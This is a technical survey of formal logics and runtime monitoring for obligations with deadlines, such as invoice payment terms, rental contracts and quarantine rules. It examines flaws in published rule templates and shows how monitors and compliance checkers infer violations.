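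A defeater, written here with ⤳, can only block a conclusion. If its right-hand side is "no obligation to pay on day 21", it stops the logic from deriving the obligation for day 21, but it does not prove that there is none.

Every formula includes a time. OBL pay:[0,30] means the obligation to pay is in force at every instant from 0 to 30, and pay:20 means the payment happens at instant 20. The last instant in the model is max. Deriving an obligation at a given instant requires an applicable rule whose interval includes that instant. Any opposing rule whose interval also includes it must be inapplicable or overridden by a stronger rule.

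### The templates applied to the invoice

The invoice norm, with a fine for late payment, takes four rules:

| Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start | invoice:*t* ⇒ OBL pay:[*t*, max] |
| End | OBL pay:*t*, pay:*t* ⤳ ¬OBL pay:*t*+1 |
| Violation | invoice:*t*, OBL pay:*t*+31 ⇒ viol(inv):*t*+31 |
| Sanction | viol(inv):*t* ⇒ OBL fine:[*t*, max] |

The obligation starts without an end date, and only payment ends it. The 30 days appear nowhere except in the violation rule, which tests whether the obligation is still in force on day 31. The intended results are:

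| Trace | Obligation to pay | Violation | Obligation to pay the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | days 0 to 20 | none | none |
| B | from day 0 | day 31 | from day 31 |
| C | days 0 to 40 | day 31 | from day 31 |

In trace B, the end rule never applies, because no fact or rule supports a payment. In trace C, the late payment ends the debt but leaves the violation and the fine in place.

The wedding cake example needs a different start rule. If the couple order the cake at *t* and the wedding is at *u*, the obligation covers only the interval [*t*, *u*]. The violation rule then checks whether the obligation is still in force at *u*.

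Governatori and colleagues vary four features of a deadline: achievement or maintenance, obligation or permission, explicit sanction or none, and persistence after the deadline or not. They reject seven of the sixteen combinations as senseless. A maintenance obligation cannot persist, for instance, since its deadline is by definition the moment it ends. Achievement obligations allow all four remaining combinations:

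| | Persists after the deadline | Ends at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sanction | invoice with a fine for lateness | wedding cake, where the couple may refuse to pay |
| No explicit sanction | invoice without a fine | dinner guests who must arrive before dinner |

Permissions can expire too. A customer who may return goods within 30 days loses that option afterwards but violates no obligation by keeping them. If a bank lets customers overdraw for at most 30 consecutive days, the duty to keep a positive balance resumes when the permission ends, and a customer who is still overdrawn is in breach.

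### Where the templates go wrong

The general violation template replaces the day count with a deadline condition:

δ:*t*, OBL ρ:*t* ⇒ viol(r):*t*

Here r is the name of the group of rules. Suppose each instant is a day, the wedding is on day 12, and the baker delivers the cake that morning. The delivery ends the obligation only from day 13, so the obligation is still in force when the wedding takes place, and the rule derives a violation. That is defensible if "before the wedding" means "on an earlier day", but not if the baker only had to deliver the cake before the party.

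The invoice rules avoid this by testing on day 31, when a payment made on day 30 has already taken effect. Testing one instant after δ would not work for the cake, because that obligation is never in force on day 13, whether or not the baker has delivered. A defeater that blocks the violation works for both:

δ:*t*, ρ:*t* ⤳ ¬viol(r):*t*

The sanction for a missing cake has a different fault. The couple should no longer have to pay, and the rule for this is

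viol(wed):*t*, OBL pay:[*t*, max] ⇒ ¬OBL pay:[*t*+1, max]

In the worked example, the couple's obligation to pay is a given fact. Under the printed proof conditions, no defeasible rule can override a fact, so the couple must still pay. Governatori and colleagues also allow the obligation to come from a defeasible rule, which is weaker than a fact. The sanction rule then conflicts with its own premise, because it applies only if the obligation lasts until max, but its conclusion removes the obligation from the next instant on. The logic can derive neither the obligation for that period nor its absence. Shortening the premise to OBL pay:*t* removes this circularity.

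The most serious fault is that the end rule's defeater covers only a single instant. In trace A, the customer pays on day 20, and the defeater blocks the obligation on day 21. The end rule cannot apply again because there is no later payment, so from day 22 the start rule supports the obligation unopposed. The obligation is therefore in force on day 31, and the logic derives a violation even though the customer paid on time. Governatori and colleagues report no violation for exactly these facts, but their proof conditions do not seem to support that result.

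If the payment is recorded as a lasting fact, true from day 20 onwards, the obligation alternates between being in force and not. The end rule applies only when both the payment and the obligation hold, so it blocks the obligation on day 21, does not block it on day 22, blocks it on day 23, and so on. The obligation is therefore in force on every even day from day 22, and this customer avoids a violation because day 31 is odd. A customer who pays on day 19 has the obligation on every odd day from day 21, and so is in breach.

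### A berth in a marina

The remedy is to let the defeater run from *t*+1 to max. The same four researchers did this in a second paper that year, *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007), which models a contract for a berth at the Hemmeland marina. The renter had to pay within 10 weekdays of receiving the invoice. With the longer defeater, the obligation to pay does not return once the renter has paid.

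The longer defeater creates a new problem when the same duty recurs. The contract renews automatically unless one party withdraws. If the marina sends another invoice for the next season, the defeater from the first payment is still active and blocks the new obligation, so the renter never has to pay again. Ranking the start rule above the defeater would not help, because then no payment could end an obligation. As in timed state sequences, the obligation's content has to identify the particular invoice.

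The rule for late payment derives a violation at *t*+11, which is correct if every instant is a weekday. If the instants are calendar days, an invoice received on Monday 5 February 2007 leads to a violation on Friday 16 February, although the renter has until Monday 19 February to pay. But a timeline of weekdays cannot represent the start of the season, which was Sunday 1 April 2007. The modeller therefore needs calendar days and a separate function that counts weekdays.

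The marina has a maintenance obligation to keep the berth available, and each day of the season that the renter cannot use it is a separate violation. Governatori and colleagues describe the right to the berth as conditional on payment, but their printed rule derives the marina's obligation from the agreement alone, so a renter who never pays is still owed the berth all summer. An exception triggered by viol(pay) would make the right conditional, and is easy to add in a defeasible logic.

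The contract contained both achievement and maintenance obligations, most of them with explicit sanctions. For the harbour rules on noise, waste and safety, the only sanction, removal from the marina, was implicit. The researchers found no achievement obligation that ends at its deadline, so they could not use the contract to test the wedding-cake template. They also found that some clauses, such as silent renewal, can be formalised in several ways with different legal meanings. The templates do not determine which formalisation to use, so the modeller has to make that legal decision.

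### Debts that survive and payments that come early

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) defines the classes of obligation that Hashmi and colleagues encoded in the event calculus, and illustrates them with Australian law. It applies them to traces of business processes, but the distinctions hold for any trace. Its example of a perdurant obligation, one that survives its violation, comes from the telecommunications code on complaints, which gives a supplier two working days to acknowledge a complaint made by email. A supplier who misses that deadline must still acknowledge the complaint.

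As printed, Governatori's formal definition gives the wrong result for the invoice obligation, which is also perdurant. Under the definition, a perdurant obligation is violated if the agent has not yet performed at some point strictly inside the period in force. In trace A, the customer has not paid by day 1, so they are in violation even though they pay on day 20, before the deadline on day 30. The surrounding text makes clear that the point should be the deadline, so the definition has to fix it at day 30 instead of allowing any point.

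The 2014 taxonomy also classifies an obligation as preemptive if performance before the trigger counts as fulfilling it, and as non-preemptive otherwise. Australian anti-money-laundering law requires some currency movements to be reported at any time before they take place, and Governatori treats this as a preemptive obligation. A supplier's obligation to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive because the supplier cannot acknowledge a complaint before receiving it.

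The difference matters when a customer pays an invoice in advance. Suppose the customer pays on day 5 and the invoice arrives on day 10. Under the 2007 rules, the obligation is non-preemptive, since a payment ends an obligation only if it is already in force. The customer is therefore in breach on day 41. Under the preemptive definition, the payment on day 5 fulfils the obligation.

The distinction disappears if the content is the lasting state "the invoice is paid", since this is already true on day 10. The preemptive definition also sets no limit on how early the performance may come, so if the content is just "the customer pays", last year's payment satisfies this year's obligation.

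### A chain of two deadlines

A compensation is a further obligation that arises from a violation and repairs it when performed. In the 2007 rules, the fine for a late invoice has no deadline of its own. Governatori and colleagues point out that legislators may need further deadlines to enforce sanctions, which leads to a cascade of obligations.

LegalRuleML, a markup language for legal rules, stores such a cascade as an ordered list in which an obligation holds if the agent has violated all the obligations before it (*Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, 2017). *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) adds an operator ⊗ to linear temporal logic for the same purpose. The operator's truth condition depends on the types of the two obligations it connects. The paper gives the condition for a maintenance obligation whose violation creates an achievement obligation, and notes that other combinations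 need similar definitions. *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance* (2019) adds time to an earlier logic of violation so that it can represent chains whose obligations have different types and time limits.

Suppose the supplier charges a late fee, payable within 14 days of the violation. The first link is "pay the invoice by day 30" and the second is "pay the fee by day 45". With the longer defeater from the marina study, the second link needs three rules:

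viol(inv):*t* ⇒ OBL fee:[*t*, max]

OBL fee:*t*, fee:*t* ⤳ ¬OBL fee:[*t*+1, max]

viol(inv):*t*, OBL fee:*t*+15 ⇒ viol(fee):*t*+15

The second deadline depends on the date of the first violation. If the first rule set placed the violation on day 30 instead of day 31, the fee would be due a day earlier.

Governatori counts a violation as compensated if, for each obligation in its compensation, the agent either does not violate that obligation or compensates for violating it. He also mentions a stricter version, in which the agent must not violate the compensation at all. With only two links, both versions give the same results:

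| What the customer does | Invoice violation | Fee violation | First violation compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trace B) | day 31 | day 46 | no |
| Pays the invoice on day 40, never the fee (trace C) | day 31 | day 46 | no |
| Pays the invoice on day 40 and the fee on day 44 | day 31 | none | yes |
| Pays the fee on day 44, never the invoice | day 31 | none | yes |

The last result is wrong for an ordinary debt. The supplier has received a small fee but not the price of the goods, yet the definition treats the violation as repaired because the compensation is only the fee. Governatori's remark that a process must account for the original obligation as well as the penalty suggests the solution. The compensation should contain two obligations, to pay the fee and to pay the invoice, both by day 45. The customer in the last row then violates the second.

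The definition also assumes a complete trace. On day 35 the customer has not yet violated the obligation to pay the fee, so a program applying the definition to the record so far would report the first violation as compensated before the customer had paid anything. A monitor needs a third status for compensation that is still pending.

A penalty need not repair the damage. Mellema and Dignum separate repair from punishment in their example of someone who drops litter in a plaza. The violation activates a second norm, which requires the person to pick the litter up within several time steps. Only someone who misses that second deadline has to pay a fine. For an invoice, the equivalent would be a reminder with a grace period, after which the supplier charges the fee. A customer who pays late but within the grace period would have a violation on record but owe nothing more.

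### Repeaters in deontic temporal equilibrium logic

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) brings deadlines and exceptions into answer set programming, a form of logic programming with efficient solvers. Its logic, DeoTEL, evaluates formulas on a linear trace and has two kinds of negation. Default negation, ¬*p*, works like negation as failure in the event calculus, while explicit negation, ∼*p*, means there is evidence that *p* is false.

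They carry an obligation forward with a special proposition called a repeater, written Rep_S(α), where α is a formula and S is a set of stopping conditions. Under the first of its two axioms, α is true whenever the repeater is true. Under the second, if the repeater is true and no stopping condition holds, the repeater is also true in the next state, unless some rule cancels it there.

A maintenance obligation repeats O*l*, the obligation to make *l* true, until the deadline. An achievement obligation is more complicated:

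A_δ(*l*) = Rep_{δ,*l*}((δ ∨ *l*) → O*l*)

Soldà and colleagues' formalization repeats a conditional until either the deadline arrives or the agent performs. The obligation O*l* appears only at that last moment, so each achievement obligation produces exactly one fulfilment or one violation. They designed it this way because placing a whole temporal formula inside O creates obligations that nobody stated. If someone must pay by January, such a logic also implies that they must pay by every later deadline, and a program can no longer count how many obligations they have met.

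For the invoice, let "due" be true on day 30. An invoice on day 0 triggers A_due(pay). In trace A, the repeater lasts until day 20, when the payment makes O pay true and fulfils it. A payment on day 30 also counts as on time, so the fault in the 2007 violation template does not arise. In traces B and C, O pay becomes true on day 30. DeoTEL defines a violation as O*l* together with ∼*l*, so a violation also requires explicit evidence that the customer did not pay. A modeller can supply this with a rule that derives ∼pay whenever there is no evidence of payment.

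The repeater then stops, so the payment on day 40 of trace C does not fulfil the obligation. DeoTEL's achievement obligation is therefore of the wedding-cake type. To represent a debt that remains after its deadline, the modeller could remove "due" from the stopping conditions. O pay would then be violated on day 30 and fulfilled on day 40. O pay would not be true on the days between, so a program that lists what the customer owes would have to look for the repeater.

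#### Duties that arise from violations

Soldà and colleagues test the logic on norms for a pandemic. Anyone who tests positive must quarantine until they test negative. Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before they test negative. But anyone who is violating the quarantine must not report being in it. If someone tests positive in quarantine, leaves without reporting, and is still outside when they test negative, they are at that moment both obliged and forbidden to report.

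Standard deontic logic treats an obligation to report and a prohibition on reporting as a contradiction. DeoTEL accepts the combination if the trace records whether the person reported, because the person has then violated one of the two. It rejects the combination only if the trace does not record this.

In the quarantine example, each violation triggers an achievement obligation to pay a fine by the end of the month as compensation. Paying the fine is represented by a single proposition, which is either true or false, so one payment can settle several violations. Someone who leaves quarantine on days 5, 6 and 7 and pays on day 7 has settled all three violations, but someone who pays on day 5 and stays out owes another fine on day 6. A legislator who wants one fine per day would need a separate proposition for each day's payment. The rule is also harsh on the last day of the month, when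 a violation creates a fine due immediately.

Cancellation needs only one more rule, which derives the explicit negation of the repeaters when the lockdown ends. The duties to quarantine and to report then lapse without being fulfilled or violated. A similar rule could cancel a payment obligation when the supplier withdraws the invoice.

The paper's benchmarks are scenarios like these, and they also cover defeasible obligations and norms about what counts as what. Soldà and colleagues show how to write each one in DeoTEL but report no run times. They plan to implement the logic with telingo, an existing solver for temporal answer set programs, and to extend it from one agent to several.

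The computational results of Soldà and colleagues are theoretical. Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. For a restricted class of programs, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary linear temporal logic, and these programs can be translated into that logic with at most a polynomial increase in size. Soldà and colleagues report that the restricted class covers all the examples in their paper, including the fine with its own deadline.

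## How a checker establishes that nothing was done

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether obligations are pending, met or violated. In DeoTEL, a missed payment deadline counts as a violation only if there is explicit evidence that the customer did not pay. Banks report payments but not failures to pay, so the monitor has to infer non-payment from the absence of a message and decide when it is safe to do so.

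### Impossible, overdue, reported

Suppose payment is due by the end of day 30 and the customer can pay only by a bank transfer that takes three days. If the customer has not started a transfer by the end of day 27, paying on time is impossible from day 28. If the monitor receives no messages between day 20 and day 36, it cannot report the violation until day 36. Interest runs from day 31 regardless of when the monitor reports the violation, but a supplier who wants to arrange credit before the deadline passes needs a warning on day 28.

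The monitor can give that warning only if the modeller has included the transfer time. Other norms can also make a violation unavoidable. Suppose a customer must pay after receiving an invoice but must not pay after lodging a dispute. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer lodges a dispute on day 12, no continuation of the trace satisfies both constraints. A finite automaton built from both constraints can detect this on day 12, because it can no longer reach an accepting state. Montali, Maggi and colleagues say in *Monitoring Business Constraints with the Event Calculus* that automata can do this, and that the computationally demanding step, building the automaton, takes place before the system runs. Their own monitor, Mobucon EC, treats each constraint separately and cannot detect such conflicts in advance, so it would show the payment as pending until the deadline.

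The automaton's warning means that the customer will break some constraint, but it does not identify which one. The customer can still pay on day 15 and violate the rule about disputes instead. With the slow transfer, the customer can no longer pay on time.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

On day 10 of trace A, the customer has not paid, but the obligation is neither met nor violated. Monitors therefore commonly use three verdicts. An obligation is met if every possible continuation of the trace fulfils it, violated if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. By day 31, the obligation from the day 0 invoice is either met or violated in each of the three traces.

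The standing norm behaves differently. Another invoice can always arrive, and the customer may fail to pay it, so no finite trace guarantees that the norm will hold forever. Montali and colleagues describe a finer scheme, published by Bauer and colleagues in 2007, which splits "undecided" according to whether the trace would comply if it stopped now:

| Trace and day | Obligation from the invoice | Standing norm, three verdicts | Standing norm, four verdicts |
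|---|---|---|---|
| A, day 10 | undecided | undecided | temporarily violated |
| A, day 25 | met | undecided | temporarily satisfied |
| B, day 31 | violated | violated | permanently violated |

Once a customer misses a deadline, the standing norm stays violated, so its verdict gives no information about later invoices. Mobucon EC avoids this by creating a separate "constraint instance" each time a constraint is triggered. Each instance is pending, satisfied or violated independently of the others.

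A verdict can also be undecided because information about the past is missing. Suppose the connection to the bank failed from day 12 to day 14. On day 35, no future event can change whether the customer paid by day 30, but the monitor may have missed a payment made during the outage. Unlike the uncertainty on day 10, which waiting will resolve, this uncertainty may be permanent.

### Trace B, message by message

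Suppose the bank reports every payment within two days, and the monitor receives a clock tick at the start of each day. The invoice is number 17.

| Day | Messages received | What the monitor does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | invoice 17 | stores an open obligation to pay invoice 17 by day 30 | undecided |
| 1 to 30 | ticks, payments of other invoices | compares each payment with the open obligation and finds no match | undecided |
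| 31 | tick | registers that the deadline has passed, but keeps the obligation open | undecided |
| 32 | tick | still waits, because the report of a payment on day 30 may arrive today | undecided |
| 33 | tick | closes the period up to day 30 and reports the breach | violated |

In trace C, the monitor gives the same report on day 33, and the payment on day 40 does not change it. In trace A, the verdict becomes "met" when the bank's message arrives, on day 22 at the latest.

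A single message is enough to show that the customer has paid, even if others are missing. To show that the customer has not paid, the monitor needs a complete record of the period. For a prohibition, by contrast, one message can prove a breach, but the monitor needs the complete record to prove compliance.

### When no messages arrive

Without the daily ticks, the monitor in this example could not close the period until another message arrived. Mobucon EC has the same limitation, as does the event-calculus monitor for commitments. If an instance is still pending after its deadline, Mobucon EC marks it as violated only when the next event arrives. Montali and colleagues call this a "best effort" approach.

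Their study of passenger ships shows the effect. Each journey between two resorts was supposed to take between 9 and 11 hours, and the monitor processed a week of recorded data from one ship. Of its 13 journeys, seven were within the limits, one was too short, and four exceeded 11 hours by 6, 8, 25 and 33 minutes. The last was still pending when the data ended. The monitor received an event only when the ship's status changed, such as from "under way using engine" to "moored", so the first event after each missed deadline was the late arrival. It therefore detected each delay only once the ship was in port. If a ship had sunk without changing its status, its journey would have stayed pending, although a maritime safety service most needs to know about such a case.

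The one other way Mobucon EC closes a pending instance is to mark it as violated when an event signals the end of the case, because nothing more can happen. This would give trace B a violation if the supplier closed the file on day 60. But if the supplier closed it by mistake on day 5, the customer would be in breach 25 days before the deadline.

Clock ticks are the more general remedy, and *Monitoring Time-Aware Commitments Within Agent-Based Simulation Environments* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2011) suggests taking them from an external clock. However, a tick only shows that time has passed. To close the period, the checker also needs a guarantee that no earlier event can still arrive. Engineers who process event streams call this guarantee a watermark. A watermark for day 30 means that every event up to the end of day 30 has been delivered.

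If all messages travel through one channel in order, the tick for day 31 also serves as a watermark for day 30, because any earlier payment would have arrived before it. If payments come from a bank and a card company, the monitor needs a watermark from each, and a failure at either one can postpone the verdict indefinitely. The two-day limit in the example is another way to obtain the guarantee. If ticks arrive at intervals of Δ and no message is more than *L* late, the monitor can report a missed deadline within Δ + *L* after it passes. More frequent ticks reduce only Δ.

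For a 30-day deadline, processing time matters far less than the wait for ticks and late messages. Montali and colleagues tested Mobucon EC on randomly generated traces of 1,000 events. It processed the thousandth event in under 100 milliseconds with up to 50 constraints, and in under 300 milliseconds with 100. When activities had separate start and end events, the time peaked at about 550 milliseconds.

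### From "not recorded" to "not paid"

The monitor's conclusion on day 33 depends on three premises:

- The record is complete: if the customer paid by day 30, the payment is in it.
- The timestamps are correct: the date on each entry is the date of the payment.
- The closed-world assumption applies: whatever is not recorded or derivable is false.

Completeness and correct timestamps are facts about the world, which the supplier can check against a bank statement. The closed-world assumption is a rule that the program follows whether or not those facts hold. Suppose the customer pays on day 29, but the bank's message is lost or arrives on day 36 despite the two-day limit:

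| Premise | Message lost | Message arrives on day 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | false permanently | false when the monitor closes the period on day 33, true from day 36 |
| Correct timestamps | unaffected, since there is no entry to date | true if the entry has the date of payment, false if the monitor dates it by arrival |
| Closed-world assumption | leads to "not paid", with nothing in the record to correct it | leads to "not paid" on day 33, then to "paid on time" on day 36 if the date is right |

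When a message arrives late, the checker may report a violation that did not occur. If the verdict is irrevocable, the false violation stays on record. If it can be revoked, the supplier may already have charged a fee by the time it is corrected. A longer waiting period makes false violations less likely but also delays every true report.

A lost invoice message causes the opposite error. The monitor never creates the obligation, so it never reports a customer who does not pay. A lost tick does less harm because the next one makes up for it.

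Some monitors track gaps in the record instead of assuming it is complete. *Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zalinescu, 2015) gives MTL a third truth value for missing knowledge, which its algorithm replaces with true or false as messages arrive. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* represents a gap by the set of all traces that could have occurred during it. If the record of trace B has a gap from day 12 to day 14, some of these traces contain a payment and others do not, so the verdict is undecided. If the gap runs from day 32 to day 34, none of them contains a payment by day 30, so the verdict is violated. In trace A, the payment recorded on day 20 fulfils the obligation whatever happened in the gap.

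Either method requires the monitor to be able to detect a gap. For example, the bank can number its messages consecutively, so that a jump from 411 to 413 shows that 412 is missing.

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) also applies the approach to data values such as invoice numbers. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) presents algorithms that are sound and complete for a three-valued logic of this kind, even if messages are delayed, reordered or lost. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a tool that processes messages as they arrive, without first sorting them into order. This lets the monitor report a payment or a forbidden act sooner, but it helps less with a missed deadline, because the monitor still has to rule out a payment in every part of the period.

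None of these methods specifies what a supplier should do if the verdict stays undecided. Someone has to obtain the bank statement, or a rule has to determine whether the customer must prove payment or the supplier must prove nonpayment.

### Trusted observers and transition networks

The survey *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) distinguishes monitors that may make mistakes from monitors that are accurate but can observe only part of the system. With an invoice, it also matters who supplies the observations, since both parties have an interest in the verdict.

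In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, a revised version of a 2009 paper, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe two ways to abuse the monitoring of a payment. If the monitor relies on the supplier to report that the money has arrived, the supplier can stay silent after being paid and have the customer punished. If the monitor accepts the customer's message that the payment is on its way, the customer can send the message without paying. They therefore require the parties to agree in advance on what counts as fulfilment and on which observer they trust to report it, such as the bank for an invoice. The observer can also be subject to norms that penalise false reports.

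The monitor represents each norm as a transition network with five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Each arc between states has a condition and the name of the observer responsible for reporting it. For the invoice norm, the condition for "not violated" is that the customer has paid or at most 30 days have passed. The condition for "expired" is that the customer has paid or more than 30 days have passed.

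In trace A, the network is in "not violated" until the payment on day 20, then moves to "expired". The monitor counts this as fulfilment because the norm expired without being in violation. On day 31 of trace B, the network could move either to "violated" or directly to "expired", because the conditions on both arcs are true. The monitor has to try the arc to "violated" first. In the other order, it would report every missed deadline as fulfilled. In trace C, the norm has already expired when the late payment arrives, so a modeller who wants to track the remaining debt needs a second norm.

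Modgil and colleagues tested the monitor on an aerospace contract that gave a service site seven days to repair an engine, with minutes standing for days. An order arrived at 13.00. In one scenario no repair message followed, and at 13.08 the monitor reported a violation. The prototype checks every network once a second, but the printed algorithm checks them only while messages are in the queue, so without ticks it would wait indefinitely in this scenario.

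The arcs to "violated" require the absence of a repair message. By the formal definition, the monitor can follow an arc only if it has received a message for each of its conditions, so the observer has to report that no repair message was sent. In the prototype, the observer derives this by negation as failure. The closed-world assumption therefore applies to the observer's records instead of the monitor's, which is an improvement if the observer is more likely to have a complete record, as a bank probably would for payments into its accounts.

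The same test can give the wrong result if the evidence is poorly chosen. A repair counts as done when the service site sends a message saying so, but Modgil and colleagues point out that the site could send this message without repairing anything.

### Many invoices at once

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables and quantifiers to MTL, so one formula can match every payment to its invoice:

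G ∀*i* (invoice(*i*) → F[0,30] pay(*i*))

In *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues developed an algorithm that monitors a safety fragment of metric first-order temporal logic while the system runs. The restriction to safety properties suits norms with deadlines.

The variable *i* has infinitely many possible values, so the monitor cannot store a verdict for each. One solution, due to Lima and colleagues, is a tree that splits the values into finitely many groups. If invoice 17 is overdue and no other invoice has arrived, the branch for 17 leads to "false" and the branch for all other numbers leads to "true". The tree grows with the number of invoices the monitor must distinguish.

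The interval in an MFOTL formula must be constant, which is a problem when invoices have different payment terms, such as 14 days for one customer and 60 for another. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside infrastructure, addresses the same problem for requests whose time limits depend on the situation. It calculates the deadline when the request is made and records it in the event, and the monitor then compares two recorded times. For an invoice, the event would be invoice(17, day 0, day 60). This comparison detects a late payment, but if no payment arrives, the monitor still needs a tick or watermark to establish that day 60 has passed.

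### Performing the owed action before the deadline

Unlike a monitor, an enforcer changes what the system does. A reactive enforcer responds only to events, so it cannot help in trace B. A proactive enforcer can also act when nothing has happened. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, July 2025) presents EnfGuard, a proactive enforcer for MFOTL.

In their introductory example, which has the same form as the invoice norm, whenever A(*x*) happens, B(*x*) must happen within 30 time units. When A(1) happens at time 0, the enforcer stores an obligation to bring about B(1) with 30 units left. Before each clock tick, it recalculates the time remaining. If B(1) still hasn't happened when no time is left, the enforcer causes it. For the invoice, this would work like a direct debit that pays on day 30 unless the customer has already paid.

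The enforcer waits until the last moment because Hublet and colleagues want enforcement to be transparent, meaning that it leaves a compliant trace unchanged. An enforcer that paid on day 10 would alter trace A, in which the customer pays on day 20 without any help.

The enforcer also needs control over the right events. It can cause a payment only if it has access to the customer's account. Otherwise it would have to prevent the invoice from arriving, for example by blocking the order. The rule for enforcing "eventually" also requires a finite time limit, because without one there is no last moment at which the enforcer must act.

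Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies and logs. It handled a maximum of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second and was up to 30 times faster than earlier work. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies proactive enforcement to systems that combine discrete events with continuous change. Its enforcer can insert an event just before a tick if the system has not produced one, but it cannot take back an event it has already released.

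Enforcement regiments the norm, since the customer can no longer choose to break it. Enforcement still depends on a complete record. If the customer pays on day 29 and the message is lost, a monitor reports a false violation and an enforcer pays the invoice a second time.

### Checking all possible traces in advance

A monitor gives a verdict on one trace. A designer may also want to know, before the system runs, whether the norms will detect every breach they should. In *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2015) put a monitor inside a model of the agents and their environment, and use a model checker to explore every state the combined model can reach.

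In one model, norms govern a coastguard team of drones, helicopters and boats. When an unauthorised boat enters a restricted area, at least one member of the team must intercept it within three time steps. If nobody does, at least one member must report to headquarters within another three. These obligations are collective, so to detect a violation the monitor has to establish that no member acted. In a real deployment, this would require a complete record for every member, and the violation would still not show which of them was at fault. The model's monitor has complete information because it can access the whole state.

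The model checker found an error in one version of the interception norm, which was meant to require exactly one interceptor. If a drone starts intercepting a boat and a helicopter joins later, the obligation is already fulfilled when the helicopter arrives, so there is no violation. Gasparini and colleagues conclude that the norm has to be split into an obligation that someone intercepts the boat before the deadline and a prohibition on more than one agent intercepting the same boat.

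Deadlines greatly increase the computation this kind of checking needs. If the model stored the current time, it would have infinitely many states, so each active obligation has a timer instead. Even so, with three team members, two unauthorised boats and all the norms, the model checker explored 870,165 states in 25 hours. Shortening both deadlines from three steps to one reduced this to 75,245 states and 16 minutes. A 30-day payment term in daily steps would give each timer about ten times the range of a three-step deadline. Each open invoice would also need its own timer, as it would need its own clock in a timed automaton.

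## Checking business processes against obligations with deadlines

Design-time compliance checking examines a procedure before the next case arrives, such as a company's procedure for handling invoices. It works out every way of carrying out the procedure and looks for one that breaks an obligation. In *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on business process compliance published between 2000 and 2015. They classed 28% of the approaches as design-time checking, 32% as run-time checking, 10% as auditing, and the rest as organisational frameworks or hybrids. They also observed that new approaches were becoming rarer. Their selection rules may exaggerate this decline, because they excluded papers with fewer than five citations, and papers from 2015 had little time to collect five before the search ended that December.

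### From a process diagram to traces

A process model is a diagram of tasks, with connectors that determine their order. In a sequence, one task follows another. In an AND block, all branches run, in any order. In an XOR block, exactly one branch runs. A trace lists the tasks in one complete run and the state after each.

The diagram alone does not show what a task achieves, so the modeller annotates each task with its effects. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, write an annotation as a set of literals, which are propositions or negated propositions that hold once someone has carried out the task. If *L*₁ is the state before the task and *L*₂ is the annotation, the new state is

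*L*₁ ⊕ *L*₂ = (*L*₁ without the negation of any literal in *L*₂) ∪ *L*₂

So everything stays true until a later task contradicts it.

Suppose a customer's accounts department receives an invoice, then either pays it or files it without paying, and finally closes the month's accounts:

SEQ(start, receive, XOR(pay, file), close, end)

The annotations are "invoice" for receive, "paid" for pay, "filed" for file and "closed" for close. The company must pay before it closes the accounts. This is an achievement obligation with "invoice" as its trigger, "paid" as its content and "closed" as its deadline condition. The XOR block gives the process two traces:

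| Task | State if the company pays | Obligation | State if it files the invoice | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ¬paid | none | ¬paid | none |
| receive | ¬paid, invoice | pending | ¬paid, invoice | pending |
| pay or file | paid, invoice | met | ¬paid, invoice, filed | pending |
| close | paid, invoice, closed | met | ¬paid, invoice, filed, closed | violated |

In the trace without payment, the checker derives the violation from ¬paid, which has been in the state since the start. No task in the diagram produces that literal. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, require the start task's annotation to contain the negation of whatever the obligation requires, which they call the "complementary start" assumption. They note that a symbol for missing literals would have the same effect.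 Governatori's 2014 paper on regulatory compliance uses neither and treats content as unachieved if it is not in the state. All three approaches make a closed-world assumption, which is safer here than in a monitor because a process model lists everything that can happen in it, whereas a payment log may have gaps.

The filing task does not contribute to the violation, since a dummy task with no annotation would give the same result. The branch must still contain some task, because the definition of a process block does not allow an empty block. As in dynamic logic, the modeller has to represent doing nothing as a step.

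A process that stalls is harder to represent, because every trace in the model runs to the end. If an employee leaves an invoice in a drawer, the real process stops after "receive", but a diagram with the single path "receive, pay, close" still passes the check. The checker can find the missed payment only if the modeller has drawn a branch that omits payment.

### The checking algorithm

Regorous, the compliance checker that Governatori's paper presents, goes through the traces one at a time:

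1. Generate a trace of the process.
2. At each task, update the state with the task's annotation.
3. Apply the rules to the new state to find which obligations enter into force, and add them to those carried over from the previous task.
4. Determine which obligations the trace has fulfilled or violated and which are pending. For each violation, check whether the trace has compensated for it.
5. Repeat for every other trace.

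The rules are written in FCL (Formal Contract Language), which combines defeasible rules with compensation chains. In one of Governatori's examples, a restaurant with permission to sell alcohol must display its licence, and must pay a fine if it does not. Each obligation has a label that gives its type. For instance, the duty to pay the fine is non-preemptive, so the restaurant cannot pay it before the violation occurs.

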